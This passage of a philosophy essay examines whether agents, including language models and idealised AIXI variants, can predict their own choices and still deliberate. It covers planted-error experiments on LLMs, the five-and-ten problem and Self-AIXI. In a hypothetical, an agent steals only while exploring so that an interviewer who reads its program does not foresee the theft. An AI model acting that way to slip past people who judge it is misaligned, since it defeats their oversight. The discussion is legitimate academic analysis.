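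An experiment by Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, fits this explanation. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then rate him as a leader. In half of the 900 trials they told the model which essay to write. In the other half they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The model's ratings moved towards the view in the essay it had written, although they had told it not to rely on the essay. The gap between the ratings after favourable and hostile essays was about 3.2 standard deviations when the essay was assigned and 4.2 when the model had supposedly chosen it.

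Lehr and colleagues had predicted that the offer of a choice would make no difference, and they concluded that GPT-4o has something that works like a human self. A simpler explanation is available. An essay that someone wrote freely is better evidence of her opinions than one she wrote under orders, so a model that had learned to predict authors would produce the same pattern. (Freedom has the opposite role here from the one in the agency theory. A free act, as Menzies and Price define it, reveals nothing about what led to it, whereas an onlooker learns most about a person from what she does when nobody is forcing her.)

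*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model's record contains mistakes. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up, which required no planning. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong. By the hundredth turn, models were less accurate than at the start even if every earlier answer was correct, and their accuracy fell further as the proportion of planted errors rose. The planted errors also affected larger models, but not recent models that reason at length before answering.

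Sinha and colleagues suggest that models do this because they are trained to predict what is likely to come next. A page of wrong totals is good evidence that the next total will be wrong too, so the prediction may be reasonable. But a model that acts by producing what it predicts will then get the sum wrong. This closely resembles the inference from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this", which Joyce called a fallacy. The experiment also bears on how a subject tells her own acts from other events, a question Ortega left open, because the models repeated a pattern of errors that researchers had planted in their record.

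Models that reason at length may still be misled by earlier errors on harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that including failed attempts in the prompt reduced performance by 10–20%. The new errors were structurally similar to the old ones. The effect persisted even when a model was told that an attempt was wrong, or correctly judged this for itself. If the models had only been treating the attempt as evidence about the answer, this information should have cancelled its influence. Some of the effect may therefore be imitation that involves no inference, even a mistaken one.

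### What a machine can learn about itself

An earlier answer is sometimes good evidence. If a model spent an hour on a proof and kept only the conclusion, it should give that conclusion some weight, as Marple might rely on a note of what she thought before lunch. Its record can also tell it what it is like. Suppose the machine in the two-box game may have a fault that makes it pick left 90% of the time, and gives this a credence of 0.5. If it picks left four times running, its credence in the fault should rise to

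0.9⁴ / (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴) = 0.91

Here the machine should keep the probability of its own actions in the calculation, because its actions depend on whether it has the fault. If the fault is unrelated to the prize's location, the machine should still leave that probability out when it estimates that location.

Language models could benefit from this kind of evidence, since they seem to know little about themselves without it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own conduct with what they did in nine behavioural tests, including one of whether they give in to pushback. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. It was 0.28 when they saw the items but answered about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

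Training a model on a record of its own behaviour can teach it to make some narrow predictions about itself. But the training also changes the behaviour, so the record describes the model as it was before the training.

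## Can a machine that predicts its own choice still compare its options?

A machine that could read its own program might predict its choices far better than a machine that has only a record of its past choices. Suppose it becomes certain that it will go left at the next fork. To compare the two roads by the evidential rule, it needs the probability of a good outcome given that it goes right, which is P(good outcome and right)/P(right). Both probabilities are 0, so the ratio is undefined. The machine could follow Hájek and assign the conditional probability directly instead of calculating it from that formula, but it might have little evidence for choosing a number.

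The material conditional, which logicians often use, doesn't help the machine compare its options either. It makes "if A, then B" false only when A is true and B is false. Since the machine won't go right, "if I go right, I will find a fortune" and "if I go right, I will fall off a cliff" are both true.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) traces such difficulties to the agent being part of the world it models. A video game player can model the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, without including herself in the model. An embedded agent, by contrast, is trying to predict a world that includes its own choice.

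### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, a machine can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program. It also knows the program that describes its world, in which it simply gets the bill it takes. To choose, it does the following:

1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
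2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the machine searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5. It would take the $10 if it found none.

Let M be the misleading statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose that M has a proof. The machine will find the proof and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0. It will then get $5, so the first half of M is true. The second half is also true, because the machine won't take the $10, and an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So if M has a proof, M is true.

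This doesn't yet show that M has a proof. The remaining step is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of proof can establish that M is true if M has a proof, then it can prove M outright. To see why, consider a sentence L that refers to itself:

L: "If L has a proof, then M is true."

Suppose that L has a proof. The machine could then prove L, and by checking that proof it could also prove that L has a proof. Together these give it a proof of M. We already know that if M has a proof, M is true. So if L has a proof, M is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L. L therefore has a proof, which means M is true. The machine can follow this reasoning too, so it proves M and takes the $5.

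M is true because the machine doesn't take the $10. The machine's mistake is to treat M as a reason for leaving the $10 behind. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes this mistake to using a logical "if" where the problem needs a counterfactual one. That seems right, since "if I took the $10, I would get $0" is plainly false. But the machine still needs a way to work out which counterfactuals are true.

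Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the program slightly by having the machine take the $5 when it finds a proof. A fairer machine would look for any proof of what taking each bill leads to, then take the better bill. If it tried short proofs first, it would soon prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But in a world that is harder to predict, proofs like that one get longer while misleading proofs hardly do, so the machine may find a misleading proof first.

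The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure in an agent whose credences work like prices in a betting market. A trader can bet that the $10 would turn out to be worthless if the agent took it, which leads the agent to take the $5 instead. Taking the $5 cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

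The possibility of hardware failure can give a machine some doubt about what it will do, but this doubt may not help it compare its options. Demski and Garrabrant describe a machine that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of an outcome given that it goes right is now defined, but it describes a machine that is probably broken and can expect all sorts of other trouble. If the machine goes left *because* of this reasoning, it may never find out that the road on the right is better.

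### Keeping the prediction out

A designer could try to make the crowding-out thesis true of the machine by preventing it from predicting its choice, much as Total Dice Head did by unplugging its processor. But on the standard Bayesian view, a rational agent gives credence 1 to every logical truth, and the output of a known program on a known input is a logical truth. The designer would have to hide the program from the machine or give up that part of the Bayesian view. Banning forecasts might also fail to solve the five-and-ten problem, because the machine there doesn't start with a forecast. It goes wrong when it works out what would follow if a certain proof existed. Even if it doesn't know which bill it will take, it still needs a way to work out what taking the $10 is worth.

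A milder remedy is the chicken rule, which makes a machine do something at once if it proves that it won't. If its proofs are reliable, it can never prove that it won't take the $10, so the argument for M fails. Levi held that something is an option only if the agent's beliefs leave it open, and the chicken rule ensures that they do. The rule would be a bad one for people, though, because Hieronymi's woman, who knows that she will adopt a child, would have to give up the adoption just because she was sure she would go through with it.

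### Cutting the act from its causes

The do-operator solves the five-and-ten problem. The machine takes the program that describes its world, replaces its own choice with "10" and reads off the result, which is $10. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* discusses a fix of roughly this kind, along with the reply that it is basically causal decision theory and may fail in other problems. One is the absent-minded driver, whose route has two identical exits and who can't remember at either whether he has already passed the other. He makes the same decision at both exits, but an intervention at one leaves his decision at the other unchanged.

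It is also unclear what the machine supposes when it replaces its choice. Soares and Fallenstein argue that embedded agents need counterfactuals about things that are logically impossible. If a program returns 5 on a certain input, its returning 10 on that input is as impossible as 7 being even. Lewis's small miracle can make a circuit misfire, but it can't change what the program returns. This difference matters when another machine runs the same program, because a misfire in one machine wouldn't affect the other, but a different output from the program would change what both machines do.

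Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who swaps one choice for another has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and they think making this division is most of the task. A programmer outside the problem can do it easily, but the machine can't simply observe where the division falls. Price might say that the agent's own point of view supplies it. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that agents invent their counterfactuals, and object that it doesn't explain what intelligent agents do when they decide. I think it is fair to ask an agency theorist for that explanation, because the machine in the five-and-ten problem has a point of view and two options and still relies on the wrong conditional.

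### Acting at random

The machine could instead find out what the $10 is worth by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, an agent takes each available act with some small probability, whatever it thinks of the act. A machine that explores by taking the $10 in one round out of a hundred will have taken it about ten times after 1,000 rounds, and received $10 each time. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might conclude only that the $10 is worth $10 in the rounds when it explores.

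The method needs many similar rounds, and it assumes that a random act has the same consequences as a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can even read the agent's program. Suppose the job pays $100 and a guard who steals gets another $20. If the agent steals only when it happens to be exploring, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may overlook it, so the agent makes $120 and learns that stealing pays. But if it stole habitually, the interviewer would foresee this and not hire it, so it would make nothing.

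This bears on the agency theory because Price used random assignment to decide which correlations a chooser in Newcomb's problem could exploit. By that test, stealing is an effective way for the guard to get more money. That is right in one sense, since a guard who already has the job gains $20 by stealing. But the interviewer reads the agent's policy beforehand and won't hire an agent whose policy is to steal. If an experimenter randomly assigned policies instead of single acts, the agents assigned to steal would stay unemployed. So the test can give a sensible answer about the act and another about the policy, but it doesn't determine which of the two the agent is choosing.

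### An agent that learns its own habits

None of these remedies explains how a machine could make good use of its predictions about itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an idealised agent that does. The agent, Self-AIXI, is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more credence and plans by searching through all its possible future acts. No computer could run AIXI. Self-AIXI replaces most of the planning with predictions of its own future acts.

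Self-AIXI has separate credences about which environment it is in and which policy it is following. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act after any history. Self-AIXI updates its credences about the environment on what it observes, and its credences about its policy on what it does. So it doesn't treat its acts as evidence about the environment. The same is true of an agent that uses the Bayesian control rule.

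To choose, the agent gives each available act a a value:

Q(a) = the sum over observations e of P(e given the past and a) × (the reward in e + γ × V)

Here V is the total reward the machine expects afterwards if it acts as it predicts, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The machine then takes the act with the highest value. It relies on its forecast of its later acts instead of searching for the best series of them.

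Suppose every day the machine can take $5 or enter a room with two labelled envelopes, one holding $20 and the other nothing. If it gives itself a 0.3 chance of picking the full envelope, the room is worth $6 to it (ignoring γ), so it goes in, compares $20 with nothing and takes the $20. Its forecast of itself improves over time, and the value of the room rises towards $20. But if it had started with a forecast of 0.2, the room would have been worth only $4. It would have taken the $5 every day and never seen what it would do in the room, though it might have learned from other choices that it usually takes the larger sum.

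Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected rewards converge to AIXI's. They assume that the policies Self-AIXI considers include the one it follows, and that it is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this second condition means that it wouldn't fall much further short of the best possible conduct after acts it rejects than after acts it performs. The machine that gives itself a 0.2 chance breaks this condition if it never gets better at predicting what it would do in the room. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

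The first assumption is also hard to guarantee, because the agent's policy depends on its beliefs about its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that this assumption is easy to satisfy with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle can answer at random where a definite answer would refute itself. Ismael's computer faced such a question when it was asked whether its next answer would be "no". Even with an oracle, the agent has to explore enough to learn what its environment is like, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out. But too much exploration can be fatal, and Catt and colleagues aim for a modest kind of convergence partly because agents that meet some stricter standards are certain to die.

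Self-AIXI avoids 0/0 because each environment it considers specifies what would follow any act, including acts the agent is certain it won't perform. It can be sure that it will take the $5 and still expect that taking the $10 bill would get it $10. It can do this because Catt and colleagues separated the agent from its environment in advance, so although Self-AIXI models itself, it doesn't model itself as part of the world.

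### Agents that resemble each other

Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, an agent that uses one set of hypotheses to predict both its acts and its observations, so each act can change its beliefs about the environment. They show that if an adversary picks its acts, joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment that repeats each act back. They don't know whether it would ever pick such acts itself.

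In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a similar design for worlds with several agents. Their agent has credences over "universes", each of which describes the agent's behaviour and everything else. One version plans its future acts in full without using its self-predictions. Another looks one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, and uses its self-predictions to forecast its later acts. If the agent gives some credence to the universe it is in, its predictions of itself and others become accurate in the long run.

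To avoid 0/0, Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every possible history some probability, and they note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. This ensures that the conditional probabilities are defined, but not that they are sensible, as in the case of the cosmic ray. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in a universe where it always takes the $5 and the money is genuine, and 0.01 in a universe where it acts at random and either bill is worth $0 or $5 with equal chances. Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe, so the agent expects only $2.50 from the $10. It expects about $4.99 from the $5 and takes that, and nothing it sees afterwards shows that it was wrong about the $10. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same problem for agents of the older, separated kind, which may never depart from a habit because they believe that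 any departure would be a disaster.

The design also bears on whether an act should count as evidence about similar agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a machine plays one round against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.8 that the other player runs its program and will do whatever it does. Otherwise the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the machine treats its act as evidence, its options are worth:

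Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defect: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

So it cooperates, as it would with any credence above ½ that the other player runs the same program. If it treats its act as an intervention, the probability q that the other player cooperates is the same whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 2q + 1, so it defects.

In none of the universes that the machine considers does its act affect the other player's. The acts are correlated because the machine doesn't know which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing the agent's credence in a policy and an environment together with the product of its credences in each:

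log (P(policy and environment) / (P(policy) × P(environment)))

If the machine is equally likely to cooperate or defect, its credence that both players cooperate is 0.45. The product of its separate credences that each player cooperates is 0.25, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two figures is about 0.85 bits. If this value is 0 for every pair of actions, the machine behaves just like an agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. One argument is that a preference for simple hypotheses will always create some connection, because a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

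This is a good reason to predict similar agents from what one knows about oneself, but a causal decision theorist can do that too. She can estimate q from her own past conduct and then hold it fixed when she compares her options. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for letting the act count as evidence in the choice itself. It allows agents to cooperate where causal reasoners can't, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason is weak, since the imitating machine in the two-box game went wrong by conditioning on its own pick. Its pick was unrelated to the prize, whereas two copies of a program do tend to act alike. An agent needs hypotheses that distinguish these cases, and Meulemans and colleagues accept that their measure could also pick up connections unrelated to similarity.

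An agency theorist who relies on random assignment will reach different answers depending on what she assigns. If a coin settles what one machine does, its act is no longer a sign of what its copy will do, and the machine does better by defecting, but if the coin settles which program both machines run, the cooperating pairs do better. As with the security guard, the answer depends on what the agent is choosing. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent may think it controls both copies or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. They consider treating exact copies as fully under the agent's control and similar agents as less so, but they don't know how to make that precise.

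### Stored predictions

Self-AIXI looks like a counterexample to the strong form of the crowding-out thesis. It has act credences whenever it chooses, since its beliefs about its policy give each available act a probability. Partial Dice Head also had a credence about its move, but Self-AIXI is a better counterexample because it takes the act with the highest expected reward, while Partial Dice Head moved at random. No computer could run Self-AIXI, but the thesis is about what is possible for a rational agent, so an idealised one is enough.

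Self-AIXI settles what it will do by working out which act is best, which is close to what Moran said about people. That is a reason to call the process deliberation, though a defender could deny that picking the largest of several numbers counts. Suppose Self-AIXI is 95% confident that it will take the $5, but then calculates from its model of the environment that the $10 has a higher value. It takes the $10, and its earlier forecast was a poor one.

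The agent's forecast of its present act plays no part in comparing its options, so Levi's phrase "useless epiphenomenon" fits that forecast quite well. The phrase doesn't fit the agent's forecasts of its later acts, because those determined whether it entered the room with the envelopes. Ramsey had already accepted that people can forecast their later conduct.

The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe depends more on its act credences. To work out what an act would be evidence of, it considers how probable the act is in each universe, and these probabilities together fix its credence that it will perform the act. If the act were half as likely in every universe, the agent would expect the same results from it, so the size of this credence doesn't make the act more or less attractive. But if the credence falls to 0, the agent can't calculate what results to expect from the act. This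 agent can therefore predict its present act and still compare its options, as long as it isn't certain what it will do. This is close to Fernandes's condition that Tamsin's beliefs must not settle what she will decide.

These designs refute the version of the thesis that rules out stored predictions. They are consistent with the weaker claim that a forecast of one's present act is no reason to perform it, since neither agent treats its forecast as such a reason. But one of them still treats its act as evidence of what its copy will do, so an agency theorist who wants deliberators to set such evidence aside can't derive that requirement from the weaker claim.
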